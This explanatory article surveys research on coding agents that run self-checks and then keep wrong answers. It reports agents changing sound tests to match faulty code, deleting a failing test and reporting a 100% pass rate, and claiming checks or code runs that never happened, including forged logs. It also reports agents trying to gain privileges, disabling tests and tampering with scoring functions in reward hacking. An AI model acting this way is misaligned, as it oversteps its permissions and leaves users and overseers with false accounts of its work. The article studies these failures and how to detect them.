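# When coding assistants check their own work and keep a wrong answer

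## What a self-check is and what a failed one should change

Coding assistants use a large language model, a system that produces text, to write software. The first ones completed single lines of code. Current ones, which developers call coding agents, take on whole tasks by reading and editing a project's files, running commands and acting on the results. Because they can run programs, they can also test their own work. A self-check is a test, calculation or simulation that a model writes or runs to find out whether its own answer is right.

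When a self-check fails, the agent can look for the mistake. It can also edit the test until it agrees with the code, or give a reason to disregard the result and submit the code unchanged. Researchers have recorded agents doing both. Whether a given case is a fault or a reasonable decision depends on how strong the failed check is as evidence, which is harder to judge than it seems.

### How the loop runs

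The model only produces text, and a surrounding program, the harness, carries out the actions. In OpenAI's account of its coding agent Codex, the model at each turn either writes a final message to the user or requests a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. The harness runs the call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The model "reads" a test result only in the sense that the result is added to its prompt, and nothing in this process forces its next step to follow from that result.

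In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) built a minimal version of such a harness, in which the model can only run Python or submit. They prompted the model to write the function, construct and run tests, and revise the code when the tests fail. The harness accepts a submission only if the model has run something at least once and the latest run ended with exit code 0, which means the program finished without an error. Any script that does so meets that condition, whether or not it tests anything.

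A test needs an input and an expected result. Software testers call the source of the expected result the oracle. It can be a textbook formula, an older program that everybody trusts, or the developer who knows what the function is for. In a self-check, the oracle is usually the model itself, working from the same task description it used to write the code, so one misreading can end up in both the code and the expected result.

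In 2022, a method called CodeT used tests written by a model to score candidate programs, but it had no step for improving them. Methods that also revise the program after a failure followed in 2023. In March, *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) had a model write up to six unit tests, small programs that run a function on one input and compare the output with an expected value. After a failure, the model wrote a short note on what had gone wrong and tried again with the note in its prompt. In April, *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023) prompted models to write a program, explain it in plain language next to the results of running it, and state whether it was correct. The loop stopped when the feedback was "correct" or the turns ran out.

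In August 2023, Zhou, Wang and colleagues added an instruction to the prompt of a GPT-4 model that could run Python, telling it to verify its mathematical answers with code. The model judged each answer true, false or uncertain, and if the verdict was false, it produced a new solution and verified again. Accuracy on MATH, a set of hard school-competition problems, rose from 69.7% to 73.5%. Accuracy was 69.3% when the model was told to verify in words only, so the gain came from running code.

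Getting a coding assistant to check its own work took a special prompt in 2023, but such checks are now ordinary. Anthropic's guide to its agent Claude Code, *Best practices*, recommends giving the agent a check it can run, so that it can revise its work until the check passes. In public repositories, 23% of commits (saved sets of changes) by coding agents add or modify test files, compared with 13% of other commits, according to *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026).

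Models differ widely in how often they write tests, though. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examines 3,000 recorded runs in which six models from late 2025 tried to resolve 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. The prompt suggested testing edge cases but did not require it. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote new test files on 83.6% of the tasks and Kimi K2 Thinking on 97.6%. GPT-5.2 did so on only 2.4%, yet it resolved 71.8% of the issues, nearly as many as Claude Opus 4.5 (74.4%). Agents that wrote tests ran them about five times per solved issue and between six and seven times per unsolved one. About a fifth of these test runs ended with an error code, which can come from a failed test, a broken environment or another command in the same step.

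In that study, the test files contained more statements that print a value than assertions, which compare a value with an expected one. A printed value comes with no expected result, so the model decides whether it looks right only after writing the code and seeing the value.

### Four responses to a failed test

In an invented example, an agent is asked to write a function that reports whether a year is a leap year, and its code checks only whether the year is divisible by four. The test expects 1900 to be an ordinary year, but the code reports a leap year, so the test fails. The test is right, because century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400. An agent in this position can do one of four things.

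1. Correct the code, here by adding the rule for centuries.
2. Correct the test, if the test really is wrong. That would be the case if the code already had the century rule and the test expected 2000 to be an ordinary year.
3. Change a sound test, by making "leap year" the expected result for 1900, or by quietly replacing 1900 with 1901, an ordinary year that the faulty code gets right.
4. Dismiss the result: leave the test failing and write that nobody will use the function for dates before 1950, though nothing in the task supports this.

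Test accommodation means changing a sound test so that wrong code passes, and Hamdi and colleagues count it as a separate category of failure. Explaining away means dismissing a result for a reason that no evidence supports. Some dismissals are correct, and evidence can show this. If a test fails because a software package is missing, the agent can say so, install the package and run the test again to confirm the cause.

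Correcting a bad test and changing a good one so that wrong code passes can both appear as a single edited line in a test file. Editing tests is also normal work. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) reports a comparison of pull requests (changes proposed to a project) in which agent-supported ones more often added tests, while human-authored ones more often modified or deleted existing tests. A rule that treated every edited test as cheating would flag a lot of sensible maintenance.

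### Why a failure does not name the culprit

A failed test establishes that the code and the expected result disagree. Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) point out in *ExecCritic* that, in bug fixing, a test can fail cleanly on the faulty program and still encode a wrong expectation, or one unrelated to the reported bug. They used the same small open Qwen model for all repairs and varied only the source of the tests that guided its revisions. With no tests, the model resolved 61.2% of the issues. Tests from a separate run of the same model lowered this to 57.3%, while tests from the much stronger GPT-5.6 raised it to 65.3%. GPT-5.6 also wrote better tests. It produced a test that failed on the faulty code and passed on the developers' own fix for 87.8% of the issues, compared with 22.2% for the Qwen model.

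Older models show the same effect on much easier problems. In *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*, Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025) let Claude 3.5 Sonnet revise its answers to HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. Its first attempts were right 94.5% of the time. After two rounds of detailed feedback, accuracy rose to 97.6% when the feedback came from the benchmark's own tests, but fell to 87.2% when it came from tests the model had written itself. The model had in effect broken working programs to satisfy mistaken tests. About 89% of the expected outputs in its tests were right, but each problem had a suite of ten tests, and one wrong expected output is enough to fail a correct program. Only 57% of the suites were free of errors. Across the four models in the study, programs that failed the self-written tests on the basic problems were more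 often correct than wrong.

Those models are from 2024, and tests have improved since, but the gap between writing code and writing tests has not closed everywhere. Hamdi and colleagues gave 15 models 17 tasks from finite element analysis, a method for computing how structures deform under load, and scored code and tests separately. Claude Fable 5.1 had the best code result, with correct code in 87.1% of its attempts, but only 49.9% of its tests both accepted a correct program and rejected the faulty ones. For GPT-6 Astra, the two figures were nearly equal, at 82.4% and 82.6%. So when an agent's code fails its own test, the agent cannot assume that the test is more reliable than the code.

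### How far confidence should move

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, turns this into arithmetic. The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose the code is right with probability 0.8 before the test runs. The test fails right code 10% of the time, because its expectation is sometimes mistaken, and it fails wrong code 70% of the time. Out of 100 such programs, the outcomes are these:

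| | Test fails | Test passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code is right | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Code is wrong | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Total | 22 | 78 | 100 |

Among the 22 programs that fail, 8 are right:

P(right | fail) = (0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.08 / 0.22 ≈ 0.36

Of the 78 that pass, 72 are right, so a pass should raise confidence from 0.8 to about 0.92 (72/78). A failure should lower it to about 0.36. After a failure, the code is more likely wrong than right, but there is still more than a one-in-three chance that the test is at fault. The sensible next step is to find out which is wrong, for instance by working out the expected result a different way.

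If the agent turns every failure into a pass by editing the test and leaves the code alone, all 100 programs pass but only 80 are right. The final pass therefore carries no information, and confidence that a program is right should stay at 0.8. A user who sees only "all tests pass" and takes it for an ordinary pass will be 0.92 confident. Anyone who saw the original failure, including the agent, should still be at 0.36, because editing the test gives no new evidence about the code.

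A check of this sort is a self-confirming check, because it would have ended in approval whether or not the answer was right. A check can also be partly self-confirming. If the agent turns only half of the failures into passes, without regard to which programs are right, 89 programs pass and 76 of them are right (about 0.85). If the agent could identify and fix exactly the 8 mistaken tests, 86 programs would pass, 80 of them right (0.93), and every remaining failure would mark wrong code. The damage comes from edits made without regard to whether the error is in the test or the program. Any loop that stops only on a pass is vulnerable to this, because editing the test produces a pass as surely as repairing the program does.

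The probability that the code was right before the test matters as much as the test itself. GPT-4o, which Chen and colleagues tested alongside Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 92.1% of the HumanEval problems at the first attempt and 46.0% of a set of harder competition problems. With those rates as starting probabilities, a failure on the illustrative test above leaves the code right with probability 0.62 on an easy problem and 0.11 on a hard one. This fits what happened when GPT-4o revised its programs after learning only that they had failed its own tests. After two rounds, its score had fallen to 91.5% on the easy problems and risen to 49.1% on the hard ones. An agent that is usually right has some reason to suspect the test, but its record can't show whether it is right this time.

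A self-check that can either pass or fail an answer can be quite informative, but how much its result should count varies widely. *Reflexion* reports results for two sets of Python problems on which the unaided model was right about 80% of the time. On HumanEval, 99% of the programs that passed the model's own tests were right, as were 40% of those that failed. On MBPP, 84% of the programs that passed were right, as were 59% of those that failed. Passing on MBPP thus made a program only slightly more likely to be right, and a program that failed was still more likely right than wrong. The whole procedure lowered accuracy there from 80% to 77%. In the mathematical checks of Zhou and colleagues, answers that ended with the verdict "true" were right 95.9% of the time on average, compared with 73.5% for all answers.

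### Belief and rationalisation in a model

An agent that keeps its answer despite a failed test can be said to "believe" the answer and "rationalise" the result, if both words are used modestly. A model's belief is the answer it maintains, with the confidence it shows in its words, in the probabilities it assigns to possible outputs, or in its internal activity. The three measures of confidence may disagree, and using the word "belief" this way implies nothing about whether the model is conscious.

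A model can keep a conclusion while judging that it lacks support. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (Agolli, 2026) gives a structural reason for this. Some of the information an outside examiner could recover from a system affects which conclusions the system keeps, and some is available when it judges whether those conclusions are justified, but the two sets can differ. In Agolli's example, an agent correctly finds a security hole, then a reliable evaluator warns it that investigations like this one usually go wrong. The evaluator doesn't point to a specific error, and the warning happens to be mistaken. Keeping the conclusion shows competence if the process that keeps conclusions responds to real signs of sound reasoning that the self-assessment cannot use.

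Agolli addresses an obvious danger in this argument, which is that an agent allowed to reason "my answer is right, so this warning must be misleading" can dismiss any warning. Agolli's solution is that a negative assessment should require further scrutiny of the conclusion but not automatically overturn it. That seems right for failed tests too, and it is consistent with the 0.36 above. But an agent should be less willing to dismiss a failed test than the evaluator's warning in the example. A failed test gives the agent a specific input, expected value and actual value to investigate, so keeping the answer without investigating is hard to defend.

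A model rationalises when the reason it gives for discounting a result is not what led it to keep its answer. An agent's trajectory, the full record of its messages, actions and tool results in one run, can establish part of this. It shows that the result contradicted the answer, that the model kept the answer, and whether anything in the record supports the stated reason. Repeated runs can add more evidence. If the model still keeps its answer when the experimenter removes the grounds for the excuse, the excuse was probably not why it kept the answer. Neither method can show what the model's internal activity indicated about the code at that moment. A model that misread the output can leave the same transcript as one whose internal activity already marked the code as wrong.

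## Changing the test, or inventing one, to keep the answer

Researchers need a way to identify wrong answers without relying on the agent's own tests if they want to count how often agents alter a check to keep a wrong answer. Hamdi and colleagues had reference programs for all 17 of their finite element tasks. They ran six models as agents on the tasks and compared the submitted code with the reference programs. They then reviewed the failed runs to see what each agent's checks had shown and how the agent had responded.

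### 1,020 runs and 249 wrong submissions

Each task requires one Python function and describes the computation in detail, including the order of the results. One function updates the stress in a metal bar as it stretches and deforms permanently. Others calculate how a thin plate bends or simulate how a three-dimensional structure vibrates. Some tasks are variants of the same problem with fewer ready-made helper functions. A submission counts as correct only if its outputs match the reference program's on every input in a fixed set.

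Three of the six models, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.2, have open weights. The others were Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model worked in two harnesses. SimpleAgent is the minimal run-or-submit harness, which accepts code only if the latest run finished without an error. OpenHands is an open-source framework in which an agent can also edit files, use a command line and browse the web. An agent in OpenHands can end the session at any point, even if its latest run produced an error.

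With five attempts per task, model and harness, this made 1,020 runs. In 677 of them the agent submitted correct code, and in 249 it submitted wrong code. The other 94 ended without a submission, nearly always because the agent had used up its allowance of text. The analysis covers the 249 wrong submissions and sorts their faults into six categories:

| Category | What went wrong | Runs | Share of the 249 |
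|---|---|---|---|
| Inadequate test configuration and coverage | The tests left out relevant shapes, loads, outputs or states | 182 | 73.1% |
| Generic consistency checks | The agent took general properties, such as the symmetry of a matrix, as evidence that the numbers were right | 175 | 70.3% |
| Non-independent verification | The code and the expected result shared an unchecked assumption or error | 71 | 28.5% |
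| Test accommodation | The agent changed the test, or its reading of the result, to fit a discrepancy and did not correct the code | 30 | 12.0% |
| Unverified post-test modification | The agent changed the code after testing and submitted it without checking the new version | 15 | 6.0% |
| Ineffective test assertions | The test's conditions were too loose to detect a meaningful error | 11 | 4.4% |

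A run can have several labels, so the counts add up to more than 249. Language models assigned the labels, with instructions to ignore any fault the agent fixed before submitting.

All 249 runs contained some kind of check, and the two most common faults occurred together in 137 of them. Rarer faults could be just as damaging. GPT-5.6 Luna once allowed an error margin larger than the displacement it was testing, so a program that always returned zero would have passed. In another run, it changed its code after the tests had passed, and the new version produced a negative value for accumulated plastic strain, a running total that cannot fall below zero.

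Most of these faults let wrong code through because the tests never expose the error. In test accommodation, the check does reveal a discrepancy, but the agent changes the test to fit its answer instead of correcting the answer.

The three models with openly available weights produced 25 of the 30 cases of accommodation, although they made only 136 of the 249 wrong submissions. Kimi K3 had 10 cases in 37 wrong submissions, DeepSeek V4 Flash had 9 in 59, and GLM-5.2 had 6 in 40. Among the other models, GPT-5.6 Luna had 4 in 68, Claude Opus 5 had 1 in 19, and GPT-5.6 Sol had none in 26. Luna had the most wrong submissions but few cases, which suggests that accommodation does not simply rise with the number of failures. The counts are small and come from one branch of engineering, so the order of the models could easily change on other tasks.

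Accommodation was about as common without SimpleAgent's rule about the latest run as with it. It occurred in 17 of the 146 wrong submissions from SimpleAgent (11.6%) and in 13 of the 103 from OpenHands (12.6%), which doesn't have the rule. The rule may have contributed to some cases, since editing a test is a quick way to make a script finish without an error, but it can't explain the behaviour as a whole. Unverified changes do seem to depend on the harness, as 14 of the 15 came from SimpleAgent.

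### How a correct expected stress disappeared

The published example of accommodation comes from Kimi K3's work on the metal bar problem. Under a small load, the bar stretches but springs back to its original length once the load is removed. Above a certain stress, called the yield stress, part of the stretch becomes permanent. In kinematic hardening, permanent stretching also shifts the range of stresses within which the bar springs back. The centre of that range is called the back stress, and the function has to update both the stress and the back stress as the bar deforms.

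Kimi K3's test contained the correct expected stress, but the model's code produced a different value. Kimi K3 replaced the expected stress with a calculation that matched the code's output. The revised tests passed, but the unchanged code failed three of the five comparisons with the reference program.

Invented numbers show what such a replacement does. Take a bar with a stiffness of 200,000 megapascals (MPa), a yield stress of 200 MPa and a hardening modulus, the rate at which the back stress grows with permanent strain, of 50,000 MPa. Stretch it by 0.2%. If the bar were fully elastic, the stress would be 200,000 × 0.002 = 400 MPa, which is 200 above the yield stress. Part of the stretch therefore becomes permanent:

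permanent strain = 200 / (200,000 + 50,000) = 0.0008

stress = 200,000 × (0.002 − 0.0008) = 240 MPa

If the code leaves the hardening modulus out of the division, it computes a permanent strain of 200 / 200,000 = 0.001 and a stress of 200 MPa. A test with an expected stress of 240 MPa correctly fails. If the agent replaces the 240 with a formula that contains the same faulty division, the expected stress becomes 200 MPa and the test passes. It will keep passing for any input on which the code and the formula give the same wrong result.

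The agent could have settled this dispute without the reference program. Once the bar has yielded under tension, the stress minus the back stress must equal the yield stress, which is 200 MPa here. The back stress is the hardening modulus times the permanent strain, which gives 40 MPa in the correct calculation and 50 MPa in the faulty one. Subtracting it from the stress gives 240 − 40 = 200 MPa in the correct calculation, but 200 − 50 = 150 MPa in the faulty one.

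Altering a test in this way also hides the change. The final test has the same error as the program, so to anyone who reads only the final test file, the error looks like a misunderstanding from the start. The earlier, correct expectation is recorded only in the trajectory.

Nor was the task beyond the model. Kimi K3 submitted correct code for it in seven of its ten agent runs.

### What the 12% measures

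The 12.0% figure is the share of wrong submissions in which the judges found accommodation, not the chance that an agent will tamper with its tests. The 30 cases make up 2.9% of all 1,020 runs and 3.2% of the 926 runs that ended with a submission.

Neither figure includes the 94 runs without a submission or the 677 correct submissions, which the researchers did not search for altered tests. An agent might have weakened a sound test and still submitted correct code, for instance because it later found the bug another way.

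For someone deciding whether to trust an agent, it would be more useful to know how often the agent changes the test when a sound test has exposed a real bug. Calculating that rate requires a count of the runs in which the agent corrected the code instead, and many of those runs will be among the uncounted successes. The published counts are consistent with 270 such runs, which would mean the agent changed the test after about one in ten of these failures, but also with only 30, which would mean it did so after half.

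The 30 cases also combine changes to a test with changes in how the agent interprets its result, and the counts do not separate the two. An agent that rewrites an expected value leaves a visible edit, but one that decides a gap is just numerical error may leave the test unchanged.

A second measurement suggests a similar order of magnitude. In *TDD-Agent*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) had three models write tests for a function, then write the function, then revise both for up to ten rounds. They used 455 functions from eight Python projects and judged the results with the projects' own tests, which the agents could not see. Less than 10% of the failures came from either discarding valid tests to fit wrong code or changing correct code to fit a bad test. The reported success rates imply that the three models failed about 326 times in 1,365 runs. If the 10% refers to all three together, these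 mistakes affected at most 32 runs, or about 2%.

In both studies, the behaviour occurred in a few percent of runs or less. If these rates hold in everyday work, a developer who gives an agent dozens of tasks a week could still expect to see it regularly. The tasks in both studies are well specified, and it is unclear how the rates would change where the expected result is debatable.

### When changing the test is right

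Forbidding agents to change their tests would prevent these cases, but the agents would also get considerably fewer functions right. When Yu and colleagues froze the tests after the first draft, DeepSeek-V3.2 completed 79.6% of the functions correctly, compared with 90.8% when it could revise them. GPT-5-mini fell from 78.2% to 70.1%, and a small Qwen model from 59.3% to 57.4%. DeepSeek and GPT-5-mini did slightly worse with frozen tests than with no tests, when they only reread and revised their code. The comparison overstates the value of repair a little, because the agents that could edit their tests could also add new ones. But the tests did improve over the rounds. As the agents removed mistaken expectations, the project's real code passed more of the test suites.

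Reviewers of an agent's work therefore have to separate good edits from bad ones, starting with edits that change what a test requires. *SWE-sweep* (2026) offers a usable criterion for existing tests, which is whether the expected result has changed for the same input and setup. This covers a new expected value, a new type of error, a changed file of recorded output, or a marker for whether the test should pass at all. The criterion excludes renaming, moving or splitting a test if the expected behaviour stays the same.

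The criterion would catch Kimi K3's edit, but it would also catch the correction of a mistaken test, since it shows only that the expectation changed. It would miss some other edits. In the leap-year example, replacing 1900 with 1901 removes the inconvenient input without changing the expected result for any year.

Lee (2026), in *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair*, analysed 300 reports from a system of several cooperating agents that wrote and repaired browser tests for a company's web application. Lee found two more ways of getting past a failing test. One test required a value to be exactly 5. On the fourth repair attempt, the system replaced this with a condition that accepts any number except zero, so 4 or 500 would also have passed. In another group of tests, the system repeatedly failed to repair one case and then deleted it. The final report gave a pass rate of 100% for the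 remaining tests.

This system's job was to edit tests, so an edit alone doesn't prove anything here. The deletion was a problem because the report presented a smaller set of tests as a complete success. Lee traces both cases to the feedback. The system learned only whether a test passed and had no description of what the test was supposed to establish. The study documents that these edits happened, but not how often.

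### Checks with nothing behind them

An agent with a failing test at least has a real result. A language model can also report the result of a check that nobody ran, and in ordinary conversation the reader may not be able to tell it from a real one.

In January 2026, Tomasz Machnik published a small case of this kind. Machnik had asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older Google model working without the ability to run code, for the square root of a ten-digit number. The true root is about 92,669.8. The model gave an answer slightly above 92,670 and supported it by squaring 92,670 and comparing the result with the original number. That is a perfectly good check, if the multiplication is right:

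92,670² = (92,000 + 670)²
= 92,000² + 2 × 92,000 × 670 + 670²
= 8,464,000,000 + 123,280,000 + 448,900
= 8,587,728,900

The model gave the square of 92,670 as 8,587,688,900, which is 40,000 too low. The original number is a little less than 40,000 below the true square, so its root must be below 92,670 and the model's answer is wrong. But the original number is larger than the false square, so the answer appears to be confirmed. A much smaller error in the same direction would have left the contradiction visible.

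We can't tell from one example whether the model chose the false square to protect its answer or made an arithmetic slip and then relied on it, because both would produce the same final text. The size and direction of the error fit the first explanation. But eight of the ten digits are correct and the two wrong ones are next to each other, which can also result from a slip in long multiplication.

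In April 2025, the research lab Transluce reported a more elaborate case in a pre-release version of o3, an OpenAI model that reasons in text before it answers. The model claimed to have run code, although it had no way to do so, and defended the claim when users challenged it. The falsehood is easier to establish here than in the square-root case because the model could not have run the code, whether or not its result was right.

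It is harder to establish why a model makes such claims. Halstead and Westover gave o3-mini, a smaller model from the same family, a piece of code and told it to carry out the algorithm exactly as written and report the result. The model could not do this by hand, but it sometimes claimed that it had. In a model that does not write out its reasoning, such a claim could be a hallucination, an attempt to please the user or a deliberate deception. Halstead and Westover frequently found evidence of intent in o3-mini's reasoning text. They suggest that the training method may have caused the behaviour, and list other hypotheses and experiments that could distinguish between them.

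These models are old, and current coding agents can usually run the code they talk about, but access to tools has not ended the practice. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), a classification of failures by coding assistants, lists 86 cases in which an agent claimed to have done or investigated something without evidence that it had, and another 53 in which the agent forged evidence, such as terminal logs or data. One agent repeatedly claimed to have reversed an unauthorised configuration change that was still in place. Another crashed a program and then produced a false history of code changes that shifted the blame. These are collected incidents, so they show that the behaviour persists but not how common it is.

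In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave eight models software repairs that were solvable in principle, then broke something in the environment, for instance by making the source files read-only. In one run, Gemini 3.5 Flash had enough information after five steps to tell that only a person with higher privileges could help. It still kept trying to write to the files, attempted to gain those privileges and disabled the failing test. Some agents in the study also claimed a success that their own records did not support.

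The study recorded undesired requests, such as guessing passwords or skipping existing tests, in 3.9% of the runs in its basic set-up. All of them came after the agent had enough evidence that it was stuck. This percentage doesn't measure how often agents change or invent tests to keep an answer, because it combines test tampering with misuse of credentials and excludes changes to tests the agent wrote itself.

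### How this differs from reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a passing score without doing the intended task. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found a clear case in early versions of o3. One task was to make an operation on a graphics processor run faster. According to OpenAI's system card for the model, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring function in 5 of 24 attempts, for example by replacing the timing functions so that they recorded an implausibly short time. Across all of METR's tasks, o3 attempted reward hacking about 1% of the time.

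There, the tampering raised the score the evaluators used. In the finite element study, the score came from a comparison with reference programs, so the agent could not raise it by making its own tests agree with wrong code. Doing so could help the agent meet the condition for submitting in SimpleAgent, but in OpenHands, where 13 of the 30 cases occurred, even that incentive was missing. Those cases therefore do not fit the strict sense of reward hacking well.

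In preliminary runs of the same study, agents also did something closer to reward hacking: they tried to find the reference programs outside their workspace. Copying one would have earned a perfect score without the intended work. The researchers responded by isolating the OpenHands agents from those files.

The two behaviours may still have a common origin. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) argues that tests act as a reward when passing them ends the work. Far more programs pass a given set of tests than meet the specification, because the tests sample only a small part of the possible inputs. If the agent can also rewrite the tests, it can make any program pass. A model trained to reach a passing result might keep trying to reach one even when passing earns no reward. This is a plausible explanation of the OpenHands cases, but the finite element study can't confirm it because it did not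 examine how the models were trained.

### What evidence would separate the explanations

When an agent has changed an expected result and the code turns out to be wrong, there are at least four explanations. They predict different things, both in the record of the run and in repetitions of it:

| Explanation | In the trajectory | In repeated runs |
|---|---|---|
| Accommodation to keep the answer | The new expected result comes from the code's output or its formula | The agent changes the test when it conflicts with its own answer and keeps the same test when it supports that answer |
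| Honest repair that went wrong | The agent works out the new result from the task description or another source, and makes a mistake | The agent makes the same change when it has no answer to defend |
| Reward hacking | The change raises a score or meets a condition that somebody else set | The behaviour becomes rarer when the change no longer affects the score |
| Plain miscalculation | The error appears in an ordinary calculation, with no reference to the answer | Errors go against the answer about as often as they favour it |

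When an agent changes a test's expected result, it is usually best to check first where the new value came from. If the agent copied it from the program's output, it had no evidence that the old value was wrong. If it derived the value again from the task description but misread a term, the outcome is just as bad, but the agent did try to find out whether the test or the code was right. The finite element study would count both as test accommodation if the original test was sound and the code stayed wrong. The category describes what happened to the test and the code, so it would be a mistake to read all 30 cases as attempts to deceive.

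The agent's final report is also useful evidence. If it says "I changed the expected stress because the task defines the modulus differently", the user can check that reason. A report that mentions only the passing tests, like the one that followed the deletion in Lee's study, hides the decision. The omission does not prove intent, since an agent may leave out an edit simply because its summary is short, but it leaves the user without evidence either way.

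A simple experiment could settle the square-root case. A researcher could ask the model for 92,670² in fresh conversations, without proposing a root. If the model usually gave 8,587,728,900 there but gave a lower value whenever that supported its answer, the answer would be influencing the arithmetic. The researcher could also supply wrong roots on both sides of the true one and record the direction of each error. Ordinary slips should be about as likely to count against the supplied root as to support it, so the probability of ten errors in a row all supporting it would be about 1 in 1,024.

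A single trajectory is most reliable on questions of fact. If the harness logs every tool call and the log contains no execution, the model's claim to have run the code is false. A multiplication the model does while producing text leaves no such log, so the reader sees only a number and perhaps some reasoning, which may be incomplete.

Reasoning that openly states a plan to fake a result, as in some of the o3-mini runs, is strong evidence that the model acted deliberately. The absence of such a statement is much weaker evidence of honesty, and how much weaker depends on the model. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning its misbehaviour is harder to detect from what an observer can see. If such a model replaces a correct expected value with a wrong one and shows no visible sign of intent, the trajectory may fit an honest mistake and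 a deliberate change equally well.

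## Leaving the result alone and explaining it away

When an agent rewrites a test to fit wrong code, the final files no longer show the contradiction. An agent can also keep a wrong answer and leave the contradicting result in place, so the record of the run contains both. Sometimes the agent explains the result away. Often it gives no reason, which makes it harder to tell what happened, because the model may not have noticed the conflict.

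### Correct results that models ignored

The largest count of such conflicts comes from mathematics. In *When to Trust Tools?*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) used a language model to audit more than 32,000 solutions by models that alternate between reasoning in text and running short Python programs. The auditing model received each solution with the problem, the correct answer and a worked solution. It judged whether the reasoning contradicted the code's output and, if so, which of the two the original model had followed.

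Between 40% and 60% of the wrong answers contained such a conflict, and in more than half of the conflicts the model stuck with its own reasoning. Xu and colleagues also looked for wrong answers in which the code had returned a correct result. These made up at least 15% of the errors in every combination of four models and four problem sets.

One problem asks for the smallest squared distance from the origin to a point on the curve y = x²/2 − 9. The squared distance to a point (x, y) is x² + y². Writing u for x² gives

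u + (u/2 − 9)² = u²/4 − 8u + 81 = (u − 16)²/4 + 17

The squared term is never negative, so the smallest value is 17, which occurs when u is 16. The model's code returned 17, but the model had reached 18 in its reasoning and gave that as its answer. A single substitution would have settled the disagreement without relying on the code. At x = 4, the height of the curve is 16/2 − 9 = −1, so the squared distance is 4² + (−1)² = 17, and 18 cannot be the minimum.

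The audit figures do not prove that the models favour their own reasoning in general. Wrong answers are a biased sample of conflicts, because a model that follows a correct tool result usually answers correctly. Suppose the tool is right in 60 of 100 conflicts, the reasoning is right in the other 40, and the model picks a side at random. On average, it will wrongly keep its own reasoning 30 times and wrongly follow the tool 20 times. In an audit of those 50 wrong answers, the model would have kept its own reasoning in 60% of them, although it has no preference. A fair measure would be how often the model followed the tool across all the conflicts in which the tool was right. The audit also covered correct answers, so its data could probably supply this rate.

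The 15% figure also covers more than deliberate disregard. The judge had to decide only whether the code had returned a correct result in a solution that ended with a wrong answer, so a model that copied the result incorrectly or gave the wrong quantity as its final answer could also count. Two of the models in the study were given a prompt that described code output as merely auxiliary and let them decide whether to believe it.

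### A confidence score for the code

Even so, the ignored results cost the models real accuracy, since Xu and colleagues recovered some of it with a remedy that needs no training. When the model calls the tool, the harness pauses it and calculates how confident the model was while writing the program. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. For each token in the program, the harness takes the highest of these probabilities. The score for a program of n tokens is their geometric mean:

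C = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

The harness adds a first-person sentence to the model's text, and the model continues from there. If C is at least 0.96, the sentence expresses great confidence in the code and says to believe the result. If C is lower, the sentence expresses no confidence in the code and suggests improving the code or reconsidering the reasoning.

A geometric mean is more sensitive to low values than an ordinary average. If a program has 20 tokens, 19 with a probability of 0.99 and one with a probability of 0.5, the ordinary average is about 0.966, which would pass the threshold, but the geometric mean is 0.957, which would not. In a program of 40 tokens with one such token, the geometric mean is 0.973, which passes. A single uncertain choice therefore counts for less as the program gets longer, even if it is the choice of formula on which everything else depends.

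Eight models gained between 4.1 and 7.5 percentage points, averaged over five sets of mathematics problems. ReTool-32B gained the most, rising from 61.7% to 69.2%, but more than half of that gain came from two small sets of competition problems. One of these has only 30 problems, so the rise there from 53.3% to 66.7% is four more correct answers. Still, the gains are consistent across the eight models, so luck is unlikely to explain all of them.

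Accuracy fell significantly with a very low confidence threshold, which made the models trust the tool every time. It also fell with a very high threshold, which made them reconsider every result. Thresholds between 0.93 and 0.98 worked about equally well. The confidence score seems to help because high-confidence code tends to follow sound reasoning. When a separate model rated the reasoning before each program, the ratings rose roughly in line with the confidence scores.

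The score cannot detect a confident mistake. A model that misreads the problem and fluently writes the wrong formula gets a high score and is then told to believe the output. The models in the study were also small and open, with 4 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and all derived from Alibaba's Qwen models. Current coding agents are far more capable, and they may ignore correct results more or less often than these models did.

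### What the figures on AI scientists count

Larger models behave similarly when they work as scientific agents. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) gave three models from 2024 and 2025 (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B) tasks from eight fields, such as identifying the ions in a solution or working out the layout of a hidden circuit. The researchers examined how the agents treated their evidence in a balanced sample drawn from more than 25,000 runs.

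Claude Sonnet 4.5, itself one of the three models under study, labelled the trajectories in two steps. It first read each one in overlapping stretches of 20 messages and marked where the agent stated a hypothesis, ran a test, received evidence, interpreted it or committed itself to an answer. Every tool output counted as evidence. It then drew arrows between these items, for example from a piece of evidence to the interpretation it informed, or from an old hypothesis to its replacement. The researchers searched the resulting diagrams for patterns, and three of their figures have become the headline of the study:

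| Share of runs | What the agent did | What else can produce the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 68% | It left at least one piece of evidence unused | Routine output that nobody needed to use |
| 71% | It never revised a hypothesis | A first hypothesis that was right |
| 26% | It revised a hypothesis because of evidence against it | Few runs in which any evidence contradicted a hypothesis |

The 26% is a share of all runs, including those in which nothing was refuted, so it is not the rate at which agents give up a refuted hypothesis. The last two figures are a little more encouraging together than separately, because agents revised a hypothesis in about 29% of runs, and in nearly all of these at least one revision followed from evidence.

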